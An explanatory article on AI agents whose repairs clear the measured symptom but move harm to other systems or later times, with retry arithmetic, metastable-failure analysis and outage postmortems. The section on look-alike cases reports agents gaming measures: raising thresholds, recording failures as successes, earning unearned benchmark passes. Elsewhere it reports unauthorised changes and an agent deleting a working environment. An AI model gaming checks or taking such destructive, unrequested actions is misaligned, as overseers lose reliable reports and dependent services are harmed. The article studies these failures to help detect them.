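# When an AI agent's fix looks successful but moves the harm: detecting delayed and displaced side effects

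## What does it mean for a fix to succeed on its measure and do harm elsewhere?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, with little step-by-step direction from a person. Agents now do a good deal of repair work. Some repair code by taking a bug report from a developer, editing the program's files and running its tests. Others repair running services, such as a shop's website, by restarting programs, adding machines or changing settings. Microsoft sells an agent for running services. When the agent became generally available in March 2026, Microsoft said it had more than 1,300 of them working on its own systems and that they had mitigated more than 35,000 incidents.

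A fix is an action meant to remove a fault or its symptoms, and the usual test of whether it worked is narrow. For code, the best-known test comes from SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. According to *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026), a repair counts if the tests that used to fail now pass and the tests that used to pass still do. For services, the test is often whether an alarm has stopped. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) describes how two older test suites for operations agents judge success. ITBench counts an incident as mitigated when its alert clears, and AIOpsLab does so when every service is up afterwards.

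Microsoft's documentation for its agent describes a typical case. At 3:47 a.m. an alert fires because a web service has used 94% of its memory. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing for two hours, that nobody has recently deployed new code, and that a restart fixed a similar problem in January. It restarts the service, sees memory use at 42% and marks the incident resolved. The restart may well have been right at that hour. But a service that has filled its memory twice will probably fill it again, and memory use would be low just after a restart whether or not the underlying problem was fixed.

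The *measured symptom* is the alert, failing test or metric that people use to judge a fix. Here it is the memory alert. The *evaluation window* is the period after the fix during which its effects count, and here it seems to be a few moments. A *side effect* is a change that the fix causes but that was not part of its purpose. We use the term for harmful changes unless stated otherwise. A side effect is *delayed* if it appears after the evaluation window has closed and *displaced* if it falls on a system, team or person outside what the measurement covers, and it can easily be both.

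### The net effect of a fix

Whether a fix did good on the whole depends on everything it changed. Write Y(s, t) for the outcome in system s at time t, with higher values better. Then:

**Net effect = Σₛ Σₜ [ Y(s, t) with the fix − Y(s, t) without the fix ]**

Here s ranges over every affected system, including the people who depend on it, and t over all later times. The "without" term is the *baseline* against which the outcome is compared, and choosing it well is a separate problem. The sum also assumes a common unit, but effects such as a lost sale and an engineer's lost night seldom have one. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, point out that it is hard to balance a task against its side effects when the two are measured in different units. The sum is therefore more useful as a list of places to look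 for side effects than as a way to compute the exact net effect.

A fix's effects can be arranged in a table with a row for each system and a column for each period, and its overall effect is the sum of the cells. An ordinary success check covers only one cell, the measured system during the evaluation window. Even there, it normally compares the outcome with a threshold or the earlier state rather than with what would have happened without the fix. If the fix improves that cell and worsens the others by more, it has succeeded on its measure and done harm overall. A fix can also harm another system and still do more good than harm overall, which is a reason to look at the individual cells as well as their sum.

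### A worked example: three attempts instead of one

Suppose an online shop's checkout service calls a payment service once for each purchase, and 5% of those calls fail. The checkout team has an alert on failed purchases and asks an agent to clear it. The agent changes a setting so that checkout tries each call up to three times. This is a reasonable fix, and Amazon's guide *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* recommends retries for partial or short-lived failures.

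Let p be the chance that any one call fails, and assume for now that failures are independent. A purchase then fails only if all three attempts fail, which happens with probability p³. With p = 0.05, p³ is 0.000125, so failures drop from one purchase in 20 to one in 8,000 and the alert clears.

The cost falls on the payment service. Every purchase needs a first call, a share p of purchases needs a second, and a share p² needs a third, so the average number of calls per purchase is 1 + p + p². (This is the three-attempt case of a general formula that Mehan and Saluja (2026), in *Retry Amplification in Distributed Systems*, give for any number of retries.)

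| Payment calls that fail | Failed purchases, one attempt | Failed purchases, up to three attempts | Calls per purchase, up to three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.0125% | 1.05 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.8% | 1.24 |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.75 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 3 |

In normal times the payment service gets 5% more calls, which hardly affects it. When half its calls fail, it gets 75% more. When all of them fail, it gets three times as many, and the extra calls don't complete any purchases. The retries therefore add the most load when the service is least able to handle it. These figures assume only one layer of retries. If the web page that calls checkout also tries three times, the worst case is nine calls, and Amazon calculates 243 for a stack five layers deep.

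Whether the extra calls do damage depends on spare capacity. Say the shop handles 1,000 purchases a second and the payment service can process 1,500 calls a second. On an ordinary day the service receives about 1,053 calls a second, 70% of its capacity. Then a fault makes half the calls fail. The agent's fix pushes the load to 1,750 calls a second, more than the service can process, when it would otherwise have stayed at 1,000. According to *RetryGuard* (2025), retries help while total arrivals, including retries, stay below the receiving service's capacity, but become counterproductive once arrivals stay above it for long. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures* explains that retries may even keep the service overloaded after the original fault has passed.

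At that point the independence assumption stops holding too, because overload makes calls more likely to fail, which produces more retries. The assumption can also be wrong in the other direction, since a short fault may clear if checkout pauses between attempts. Brooker (2022), in *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers*, simulated a service that fails at a set rate however many calls it gets. Of the four strategies compared, a policy of three retries protected callers best against errors, but Brooker notes that the model leaves out overload. Mehan and Saluja simulated overload in a chain of five services with limited capacity and finite queues. When three of the five failed 60% of their requests, 55.4% of requests succeeded with no retries and only 41.5% with a standard retry policy. Load rose by a factor of only 1.34, compared with the 10.3 their formula allows, because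 full queues reject requests. The formula is therefore closer to an upper limit than a forecast, but in the simulation a much smaller rise was enough to do harm.

The new setting can also harm customers. Amazon warns that a call that times out may still have taken effect, for example when a payment goes through but the reply is lost. If that is true of one failed call in ten, the new setting will charge about 5 customers in every 1,000 twice, unless the payment service recognises and ignores repeated requests. Those customers may find out only when they read their bank statements.

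With these pieces the net-effect table looks roughly like this:

| | During the evaluation window (5% of payment calls fail) | Later, when the payment service is in trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout service | Failed purchases drop from 5% to 0.0125%. **The alert covers this cell.** | Fewer failed purchases if the payment service has capacity to spare, possibly more if it does not |
| Payment service | 5% more calls | 75% to 200% more calls, with a risk of overload |
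| Customers, and other services that use the payment service | More purchases go through; some people may pay twice | More double charges; refunds and subscriptions may stop working |

A safe version of the fix would clear the alert just as fast as the dangerous one, so the cleared alert reveals little about effects elsewhere. *Handling Overload*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes a policy that also allows up to three attempts, but lets a client retry only while retries make up less than 10% of its requests. By the chapter's estimate, this cuts the worst-case growth in traffic from just under 3 times to about 1.1 times. At a 5% failure rate, retries are about 5% of all calls, so the cap would rarely take effect, and failed purchases would fall to practically the same 0.0125%.

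### Cases that look similar

If the agent had put the new setting in the wrong file, failed purchases would have stayed at 5% and the alert would have kept firing. In an open failure like this, the team loses time but knows it still has a fault. SWE-bench requires old tests to keep passing, which turns some side effects into open failures too, but only where somebody had already written a test.

Immediate damage, such as a deleted database, is a different case because a wider check at the same moment will find it, even if the task's own test misses it. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies such checks to coding agents. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the text on a second run, and the agent manages this by emptying the source file. Across four leading models, agents passed 95% of the task tests but completed only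 37% of tasks without the harm being checked for. The benchmark consists of cases in which an earlier agent had already done that harm, so the 37% doesn't show how often agents avoid harm in everyday work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests ordinary office requests instead. Of the runs that reached the user's goal, 12.8% also changed or sent something the user had not authorised, and 4.1% did so where the request was unambiguous.

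Both benchmarks detect harm by checking the agent's actions or the state it left behind. The retry fix would probably pass these checks, because the agent edited a setting it was allowed to edit, deleted nothing and contacted nobody, and there was no overload on the day of the change. Guardrails have the same gap. Microsoft's agent refuses to run delete commands, which is sensible protection against immediate damage, but it can change a service's configuration, which typically includes the retry limit.

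Saisubramanian and colleagues note that some side effects are unavoidable and that users may choose to accept them once they learn of them. If the agent had written that its change could triple the calls to the payment service during an outage, and the payment team had agreed, the number of calls would be the same, but the increase would be a disclosed trade-off. It might still be a bad trade-off, but somebody would have a reason to add capacity or set a cap. For this to happen, the disclosure has to reach the people affected, and a note in the checkout team's change log probably would not.

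An agent can also game the measure by knowingly satisfying the test without doing the work. It could have cleared the alert by raising the threshold, or by having checkout record failed purchases as successful. Some agents have gamed benchmarks. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) audited unearned passes on a set of command-line tasks. It found violations in 10 of 78 apparent passes by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and in none of 68 by the newer GPT-6 Astra.

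One often cannot tell from the outcome alone whether an agent gamed a task or made an honest error. Fu and colleagues gave agents 20 repair tasks on live applications, for 3,000 runs in all. In 782 of the 1,948 failed runs, the change was in place when the agent declared the job done but did not survive a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. In a separate analysis, they count deliberately using a temporary recovery in place of a durable fix as a form of gaming. A repair made in honest error can lapse in the same way, so telling the two apart requires judging the agent's reasoning from the record of the run. The AI models that judged this agreed poorly in some cases.

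An agent can make the retry fix without any bad motive. If it works from the checkout team's code and metrics, it may have no view of the payment service's capacity. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent pursues a legitimate goal with an incomplete picture of its surroundings and the side effect falls in the missing part. Tests that cover too little have a similar result in code repair. *AgentLens* (2026) sorted 122 "lucky passes" by coding agents and found that 41 were partial fixes of a surface symptom, which passed because the tests did not cover the rest of the problem. Human developers make the retry mistake too, presumably while trying to make their software more reliable. Mehan and Saluja found retry code in 23 open-source Python projects, none of which coordinated retries across services. Of the 73 retry settings that stated a limit, 32 allowed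 more than five.

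## By what mechanisms does a fix move harm to another system or a later time?

A fix can move harm to another system or a later time through at least six mechanisms, and a single fix may involve several of them. Most of the evidence comes from systems that people or simple automation changed. The evidence on agents comes mainly from benchmarks.

### Masking

*Masking* means removing a symptom but not the fault that causes it. The 3:47 a.m. restart was probably an example. Suppose a service starts with 2 GB of memory in use and leaks 50 MB an hour because part of the program never releases memory it has finished with. The service has a limit of 8 GB, and an alert fires at 90% of that, or 7.2 GB. A restart brings memory back to 2 GB and clears the alert. Ten minutes later the service has leaked only about 8 MB, too little to notice on a graph, but the alert will fire again a little over four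 days after the restart. If the leak grows with traffic, a sale that triples the number of visitors shortens that time to about a day and a half, and the service may run out of memory at its busiest hour.

The trouble starts when the cleared alert also closes the incident and nobody looks for the leak. Some definitions of success make this more likely. *MicroRemed* (2025), a benchmark in which language models repair services, counts a repair as successful if the system's state after the action is within a set threshold of stability, and it lists restarts among the possible actions. A leaking service would meet that definition for days after a restart.

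The harm here is delayed, and most of it falls on the service that the agent restarted. Anyone who watches how fast memory grows, rather than how much is in use, can catch it within hours, because the restart changes the amount but not the rate. (Most programs also use more memory while they warm up, so the first few minutes prove little.)

Restarting a cache can also move harm to the database behind it. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson et al., 2022) describes a database that can handle 300 requests a second. With a cache in front of it that answers 90% of requests from memory, the two together can serve 3,000. If an agent restarts the cache to clear a memory alert, the cache comes back empty and as many as 3,000 requests a second reach the database. Most of them time out. The application can refill the cache only with answers that arrive in time, so the cache stays nearly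 empty, and its low memory use makes the restart look successful. In experiments with a similar setup, the system recovered even from a complete wipe of the cache when traffic was low, but at higher traffic much smaller losses kept it from recovering for at least an hour.

### Load shifting and metastable failure

An overload that sustains itself after its trigger has gone is a *metastable failure*. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues, 2021) introduced the framework, using examples from years of running large systems. The failure starts with a service in a *vulnerable* state, where load is high but the service copes. A trigger, such as a burst of traffic or a broken machine, then overloads the service. The overload creates more work or reduces capacity further, so removing the trigger is not enough to end it.

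Retries are the classic way to create more work. Huang and colleagues prove that a service cannot have a metastable failure as long as

**normal load < normal capacity ÷ w**

where w is the largest factor by which retries and similar effects can multiply the load. (Their full condition also includes a factor for effects that reduce capacity.) The payment service from the checkout example can process 1,500 calls a second and normally faces 1,000 purchases a second. Its position therefore depends on checkout's retry setting:

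| Checkout's setting | w | Certainly safe below | At 1,000 purchases a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1 | 1,500 | Safe |
| Up to three attempts | 3 | 500 | Vulnerable |
| Up to three attempts, with retries capped at 10% of requests | about 1.1 | about 1,360 | Safe |

So the agent's fix makes the payment service vulnerable as soon as it goes live.

Now suppose a fault halves the payment service's capacity to 750 calls a second for a few minutes. Calls queue and time out, checkout sends second and third attempts, and the load climbs towards 3,000. When capacity returns to 1,500, the queue is still full, and the service spends its time on calls that checkout has already abandoned. Nearly every new call also times out, so the retries continue. Whether a system in the vulnerable state collapses depends on its spare capacity and on the size and duration of the trigger.

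Huang and colleagues found 21 metastable failures in hundreds of public incident reports, though some are only plausible cases because the reports lacked detail. Another case from inside Twitter brings the total to 22, across 11 organisations. Retries sustained more than half of the failures in the public reports. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors, including buggy deployments and bugs already in place. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest lasted more than three days. In over 55% of cases, engineers had to shed load directly, for example by throttling or dropping requests. Because the researchers searched specifically for this kind of failure, the total doesn't show how common it is. The closest figure to a rate comes from Amazon's cloud business, where metastable failures caused at least 4 of 15 major outages in a decade.

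In two of the cases, the response to one outage contributed to a later outage or resembled its cause. After an overload at Spotify in April 2013, engineers added a lot of logging to the code that handles failed requests, to understand what had happened. In June a load spike made requests fail again, and the logging made each retry use more resources, which added to the overload. In 2014, storage servers for Amazon's SimpleDB database overloaded a locking service and, after several failed retries, took themselves out of use. The engineers decided that servers should keep retrying instead. About a year later, Amazon's DynamoDB database had an outage in which storage servers kept retrying, with a massive increase in load. Huang and colleagues present the two Amazon outages as similar, but they don't show that the SimpleDB decision influenced DynamoDB.

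This kind of harm is usually both displaced and delayed, because it falls on whichever service receives the extra load, and only once a trigger arrives. But anyone who knows that service's capacity, its normal load and its callers' retry limits can make the comparison in the table on the first day. For more complicated systems, *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) uses queueing models and simulators to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. *CSnake* (Qian, Tan and Zhang, 2026) deliberately causes faults in a test system and pieces together how they spread, looking for self-sustaining loops.

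*SREGym*, a benchmark for operations agents (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), produces such a loop with only a 50-millisecond timeout, 30 retries, 3,000 requests a second and a brief burst of processor load. With 30 retries, the formula guarantees safety only below about 3% of capacity.

### Latent defects

A *latent defect* is a fault that has no effect until particular conditions occur. A fix can add one or activate one. Suppose an agent's repair to the payment code mishandles one purchase in a million, but only during the weekly backup. A test of 1,000 purchases has at most a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem during a backup, and no chance at other times. The live service handles a million purchases in under 17 minutes, so about four purchases an hour go wrong once the backup starts, but none before then.

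The missing condition can be normal traffic. Huang and colleagues describe how engineers at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, rushed out code in 2021 that used too much processor time. They deployed it on the Friday before a long holiday weekend, when load was lower than usual, and the service became overwhelmed when people returned to work.

Rarer combinations can take much longer to occur. According to InfoQ (2025), Amazon traced its large outage of October 2025 to a latent race condition in the automation that manages DynamoDB's internet addresses. In a race condition, the result depends on the order in which processes finish. SiliconANGLE's *When well-behaved agents trigger disaster* (2026) describes how a delayed process overwrote a newer configuration with an older one while another process was cleaning up. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* notes that EC2,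 Amazon's service for renting computers, stayed down for about 12 more hours after DynamoDB was back. A success check on DynamoDB alone would have passed while EC2 was still down.

Harm from a latent defect is delayed by definition, and where it falls depends on the defect. Days without trouble are weak evidence that a fix is safe if the conditions that could trigger a defect never occurred. It is more useful to record which of those conditions have occurred since the fix, such as a backup, a traffic peak, or the loss of a machine. A team can also create these conditions on purpose in a test copy of the system.

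### Loss of a safeguard

Many errors appear because a check has stopped something, and the quickest way to remove such an error is to loosen the check. In *Fail through the Cracks* (2023), Tang, Bhandari and colleagues describe an example from Spark, a program for processing large data sets. Spark rejected any file with a size below zero, but the storage system HDFS reports a size of −1 for compressed files, so jobs that read those files crashed. The developers stopped the crashes by lowering the minimum permitted size from 0 to −1. This may have been a good repair, but the check now also accepts a −1 that results from a mistake, and any later code that adds up file sizes has to treat −1 as a special case.

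A manual cleanup led to the October 9, 2025 outage of Azure Front Door, which routes web traffic for Microsoft's customers. By Microsoft's account, a defect had produced incompatible configuration data two days earlier, and a protection system had stopped the data from spreading. The people cleaning up the data bypassed that system. The data then spread beyond the small group of sites that receive changes first and activated a latent defect at some of the others.

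A missing safeguard does no harm until something arrives that it would have stopped. This delays the harm and often displaces it, since a check may protect systems that use the data later. Unlike most latent defects, this one can be spotted on the day of the fix, because the change edits a check, a test or an alert, not the thing being checked. If the team goes ahead anyway, it can keep the old check running in a mode that only logs what it would have blocked.

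### Broken expectations between systems

In the Spark example, each program behaved as its own specification required, and the failure came from a mismatch between them. Tang and colleagues call this a *cross-system interaction failure*. In one outage at Google, a deregistered monitor reported a usage of 0 for the system that handles user IDs. The quota system treated 0 as the expected load and cut the ID system's resources, which disrupted Gmail and YouTube. An agent's fix could easily cause the same kind of failure. For example, an agent might stop a report from crashing by filling in 0 wherever a number is missing, and another team's program might then treat the missing values as real zeros.

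Tang and colleagues examined 55 incident reports from Google, Azure and Amazon, and attributed 11 of them (20%) to mismatches between systems. Those 11 outages had a median length of 106 minutes, and 8 of them spread to other services. Public reports contain little technical detail, so the researchers also studied 120 cases from seven open-source systems that companies often run together. In 51% of these cases, the mismatch was in the data passed between systems, such as its names, formats or meaning. Another 32% involved configuration or monitoring, and the remaining 17% involved control tasks such as scheduling. These figures include failures that did not begin with a fix, though Tang and colleagues observe that later changes to the software introduced many of the mismatches.

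The fixes often left the mismatch in place. In 46 (40%) of the 115 cases with a code fix, developers improved checks or error handling instead of repairing the interaction itself. In all but one case, they changed the system that made the request, so any other system that makes the same request may fail in the same way.

One of these repairs took half a year. Flink, another data-processing program, requested computing resources from the resource manager YARN every half second. When YARN took longer than that to respond, Flink repeated all the outstanding requests along with the new ones, and thousands piled up. In May 2019 the developers made the half-second interval adjustable, but they didn't rewrite the code to stop relying on a quick response until November.

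A mismatch between two systems almost inherently moves harm from one to the other. The harm often shows up quickly, since 89 of the 120 cases involved some kind of crash, although people are also more likely to report a crash than a silent error. Data in the wrong format can cause harm months later, when somebody reads it. A direct way to find such problems early is to write data with one system and read it with the other. Tang and colleagues did this with Spark and the database system Hive, and found 15 mismatches even though developers had already fixed many earlier ones. Few projects seem to test this way. Only 6% of Spark's integration tests involved another system that it depends on.

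### Co-adaptation

Sometimes other parts of a system have adjusted to an error, so correcting it makes the whole system worse. Suppose a delivery service's estimates run ten minutes too long, and the team that builds the customer app has set it to subtract ten. If an agent corrects the estimates, their measured accuracy improves, but the app still subtracts ten minutes and promises every parcel too early.

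*Fixes That Fail* (Wu, Guo et al., 2021) shows that improving one machine-learning model can worsen other models that use its output. This happened in a realistic system for detecting cars and pedestrians. It can happen even after engineers retrain the other models, so it can't be fully explained by those models having adapted to the first model's old errors.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, looked for the effect inside AI agents. Their agent handles customer requests to an online shop with four modules, each a language-model call, that run in order: one rewrites the request, one plans, a "router" chooses the tool to use, and one writes the reply. On 500 tasks, they replaced each module's output in turn with a stronger model's and measured how much a failure score fell. Replacing the router's output lowered the score most, by 1.018, and replacing the rewriter's lowered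 it least, by 0.357. They then tried to repair one module at a time by adding to its instructions five examples of past mistakes with their corrections, and ran the agent on 111 new tasks. The table shows the change in the failure score, with positive numbers meaning the agent got worse.

| Model behind the agent | Corrections given to the router | Corrections given to the rewriter |
|---|---|---|
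| GPT-4o-mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32b | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

Correcting the module most to blame made results worse on two of the three models, and correcting the rewriter instead gave better results than that on all three. The difference between the two repairs is statistically significant for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32b but not for Llama 4 Scout. The improvement from correcting the rewriter is not significant on its own.

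Yoon and Kim suggest that later modules had adapted to the router's usual errors. This is possible, but their evidence is thin. Their measure of adaptation was 98% and 96% of tasks for the two models that got worse and zero for the third, which is only three data points. The measure is also indirect, since it counts tasks in which the router does better with cleaner input, as any working router should. And when they replaced the router's choice with the correct one, the failure score fell by about 2 on GPT-4o-mini, so the later module could evidently work with correct input. A simpler explanation is that the five examples, all serious mistakes in choosing a tool, pushed the router towards other wrong tools. Either way, a team that found and patched the worst module would have made the agent worse.

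Co-adaptation moves harm to whatever uses the corrected output. The harm starts when that output is first used, so it is delayed only if the first use comes late. A team can detect it by running the old and new versions of the repaired part on the same tasks and comparing the final results rather than the part's own accuracy, which may well have improved.

### What is particular to agents

These mechanisms can all operate without an AI agent. People added the logging at Spotify and bypassed the protection at Azure, and an engineer could just as easily have restarted the web service at 3:47 a.m. But agents make such fixes faster and in greater numbers, which makes delayed harm harder to trace. If a side effect takes 104 hours to appear, like the memory alert above, a team that makes two changes a day has about nine changes to check. If agents make 20 a day, the team has about 87.

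More changes also mean more combinations. Seven changes can be combined in 120 ways of two or more, and testing each change alone covers none of them. *MedForge-RSI* (2026) reports an example from a system that detects faked medical images and improves itself in rounds. In one round, the system accepted seven changes that were each safe individually. Together they reversed its balance between two kinds of error, so that it recognised 94% of real images but only 72% of fakes. Ten further rounds did not repair the problem.

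Agents can also make several changes during one repair. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Code found the right service but tried two useless configuration changes, and a third change that a policy check rejected, before rolling the service back. People in a hurry do this too. If nobody removes the useless changes, they can become latent defects.

Several agents may also act on the same system at once. In the SiliconANGLE article, the Cisco executive Joe Vaccaro describes a hypothetical case in which three agents respond to a slow database within two minutes. One adds capacity, one removes capacity that looks unused, and one sends more traffic to the database, which goes down. The real outages in the article involved ordinary automation, but agents could plausibly complete such a sequence before a person had finished reading the first alert.

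Human engineers also often have a limited view of other teams' systems, and in Tang and colleagues' cases they nearly always changed only the side that made the request. But an engineer who is about to triple the worst-case load on the payment service can ask the payment team about it, and may remember an earlier attempt. An agent has only the information its instructions, tools and permissions give it. Where security rules allow, an organisation could let the agent read other teams' code and capacity figures. It could then look up every caller's retry limit, probably faster than a person could find out whom to ask.

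## What do incident postmortems show, and what can they not show?

Postmortems, which organisations write after their own incidents, are the best public evidence of fixes doing harm in real systems. They can show in detail how the harm came about, but little about how often it happens. Most of the detailed ones concern changes made by people or by simple automation. One example is Microsoft's final report on the November 2026 outage that cut most users of Exchange Online, its email service, off from their mailboxes. Microsoft (2026) says in the report that AI tooling did not cause the change behind the outage.

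### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

The trouble began in July, when Microsoft updated the gateway servers that carry traffic for Microsoft 365, its package of office software. The update contained a latent defect that, under certain loads, made processes on a server compete for the same lock, which only one can hold at a time. This contention used up the server's processor time and memory until the server stopped responding.

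Microsoft had tested the update under load without finding the defect. According to the company's preliminary report, quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026), the tests tended to use weaker machines with fewer cores, the parts of a processor that work in parallel. The defect is worse on machines with more cores. In a simplified example, if one core holds the lock on an 8-core machine, up to 7 others can be waiting for it, but on a 64-core machine up to 63 can.

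The company then released the update in stages over several weeks and saw no problems. *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (Williams, 2026) quotes the preliminary report as saying the update ran worldwide for more than three months "without impact". A success check covering that whole period would still have passed.

About 15 hours before the outage, a fault in Microsoft Teams switched its traffic to the gateway that also serves Exchange Online. Isolated servers began to fail in some regions. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was also out of service, so each remaining server had about 16% more work even before the Teams traffic arrived. Microsoft considers such conditions normal and says they would not have disrupted the service without the defect. At 16:20 UTC on November 12, as US traffic peaked, engineers received an urgent alert about Exchange Online.

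When a server stopped responding, the traffic system sent its users to a healthy one, which then hit the same defect. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If total traffic stayed the same, the remaining servers each faced at least five times their usual load on average. Gaps between groups of servers should have contained the failure, but Williams reports that a separate issue stopped the gaps from working.

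Engineers took about three hours to establish that overall traffic had not grown and that the load came from missing servers. They restarted many of the servers, but waiting traffic soon overwhelmed them again. They couldn't easily undo the July update either. A company can often reverse a recent change by restoring the previous version or turning off a feature flag, a switch that disables new code. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, quotes the Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna as saying that these methods could not quickly revert a bug that was several months old. Engineers had to write a new update that restored the old behaviour, restart each affected server before applying it, and restart the server again to activate it. Developing and deploying the update took roughly 15 hours, according to Slashdot. The impact ended at 16:10 UTC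 on November 13, almost 24 hours after it began, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

#### Was the July update a fix?

Several headlines call the July update a fix. Williams writes that it fixed a previous issue, and Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Microsoft’s outage started with a fix*, writes that Lamanna traced the problem to a fix to the gateway. Both are paraphrasing. In the sentences they quote directly, Microsoft refers to an "update" or a "change", and the summary of its final report mentions only a defect "introduced months earlier". The update was probably a fix, but none of these accounts explains what it fixed, so an outsider can't estimate its net effect. That effect depends on whether the update stopped a serious fault that was already hurting customers or removed a minor nuisance.

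The outage also involved two automatic fixes. Switching gateways was meant to keep Teams running, but it moved load onto servers that Exchange Online needed. Redirecting users from failed servers was meant to keep them connected, but it spread the failure. Later, Teams and SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, recovered earlier than Exchange Online partly because they moved their traffic off the affected gateway. Whether moving traffic helped or did harm therefore depended on whether it removed load from a vulnerable gateway or added to it.

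The harm also reached services that someone checking the gateway might not have watched. Microsoft lists 14 affected products. Alerts in Purview, which companies use to enforce their data policies, may have been late. A security feature that removes malicious emails after delivery lacked up-to-date threat information and may have acted more slowly than usual. Some people may have been unable to print. Microsoft says that no mail was lost, but some delayed messages expired, and their senders received failure notices. Those messages were addressed to consumer mailboxes that had been inactive for more than 30 days.

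### Other outages in which a remedy added to the harm

Another Microsoft outage, in January 2026, lasted more than nine hours, according to CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* (2026). TechRadar's *Major Microsoft 365 outage left users without access to emails and files* traces the outage to part of the company's North American infrastructure and reports that engineers spent hours rebalancing traffic. Microsoft said during the outage that a load-balancing change meant to speed up recovery had introduced further imbalances. Engineers were still watching the traffic closely when this side effect appeared, so they had a good chance of connecting it with the change.

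In the Amazon outage of October 2025, the harm outlasted the first repair. The outage began with the race condition in DynamoDB's address automation described in the previous section. By Amazon's account, engineers restored DynamoDB's addresses within about three hours, but EC2, the service for renting computers, had meanwhile lost track of many of its physical machines. The EC2 system that manages those machines tried to reconnect to all of them at once. This took so long that attempts timed out and rejoined the queue, and the system stopped making progress. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually got the system working by limiting new requests and restarting some of its servers.

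Then a safety mechanism in Amazon's load balancers caused more trouble. The load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, regularly check each machine's health and stop using those that fail. New EC2 machines were starting before their network settings had reached them, so some failed the check even though the machines themselves were fine. The load balancers repeatedly removed capacity and restored it until engineers turned off the automatic removal. An operations agent that relied on the same health checks could easily have made the same mistake.

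In 2017, the reliability engineer Lorin Hochstein conjectured that once a system is reliable enough, most of its major incidents will involve either a person's attempt to mitigate a minor incident or unexpected behaviour by a part whose main purpose is to improve reliability. The January load-balancing change fits the first description, and the Teams failover and Amazon's health checks fit the second. These cases only weakly support the conjecture, because they were chosen for involving a remedy that played a part in the incident. The pattern may also arise because reliable systems have a lot of protective machinery and engineers intervene in nearly every serious incident, so the machinery and the interventions will often appear in postmortems even if they prevent far more harm than they cause.

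Hochstein also expects incidents from on-call agents, which respond to alerts on running services. That would follow from the conjecture, because such an agent is added to improve reliability and also tries to mitigate minor incidents. But diagnosis was slow in the November outage, and an agent that had connected the failing servers with the July update in the first hour might have saved Microsoft much of a day. To do that, it would have had to look beyond recent changes. An agent that just kept restarting servers would have done no better than the engineers.

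### Incidents involving agents

There is much less public evidence about changes made by agents. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had been involved in a 13-hour interruption in December 2025. Engineers had let Kiro make changes, and it chose to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, specifically an engineer's overly broad permissions, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It also said the interruption affected only the service customers use to examine their costs, and only in one region.

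Both accounts can be true, because a person can mistakenly give an agent permission for a destructive action that the agent then chooses to take. Better permissions would have prevented this interruption, but they would do less against a harmful fix that uses only permissions the agent needs, such as the change to the retry setting in the checkout example.

In March 2026, after further reports linked AI-assisted changes to problems in Amazon's shopping business, the company said that only one of the incidents it had reviewed involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. If this account is correct, the agent's contribution reached the live system through a person, so a log of the agent's own actions might not show it.

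The following table sorts the cases by when and where the harm appeared.

| Action | Who or what took it | When the harm appeared | Where it fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| July gateway update at Microsoft | People, as far as the reports show | More than three months later | The gateway, Exchange Online and the services that depend on it |
| Switch of Teams to another gateway | Automation | Isolated failures within hours, a global outage after about 15 | Exchange Online and other users of that gateway |
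| Load-balancing change in January | Microsoft's engineers | During the same outage | Other parts of the same infrastructure |
| Removal of machines that failed health checks at Amazon | Automation | During the same outage | Customers using the load balancers |
| Deletion of an environment by Kiro | Agent, with permissions from an engineer | Immediately | The service that used the environment |

The only action in the table by an AI agent did immediate harm, but this doesn't show that agents' fixes rarely do delayed harm. When an agent deletes an environment, the failure and its cause are obvious, but when an agent's bad setting causes trouble months later, it may look like an ordinary configuration error.

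Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) studied 547 safety failures of coding agents and found that over 65% occurred during bug fixing or setup. Repair work is therefore an important place to look for harm, but this finding doesn't establish that it is riskier than other work. That depends on how much of coding agents' work is bug fixing or setup. If the share is 65%, failures are no more common there than elsewhere, but if it is only 30%, they are more than four times as common per task.

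### Why postmortems cannot give a rate

Postmortems can't show how often fixes do harm, because they leave out nearly all the successful fixes. Microsoft's operations agents had mitigated more than 35,000 of the company's own incidents by March 2026. If 1% of those mitigations later did harm, there would be about 350 harmful ones, while a rate of 0.01% would mean three or four. Public postmortems can't show which rate is closer to the truth, because most of the 350 would probably be too small to publish.

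The same problem affects a study of ordinary automation from before on-call agents were common. In 2024 the VOID, a public collection of software incident reports, screened 459 reports and analyzed the role of automation in 189 of them. People were needed to resolve 75% of those 189 incidents. This suggests that when a problem is serious enough to write up, people usually have to help solve it. It doesn't show how often automation fails overall, because an incident that automation resolves in seconds rarely leads to a written report.

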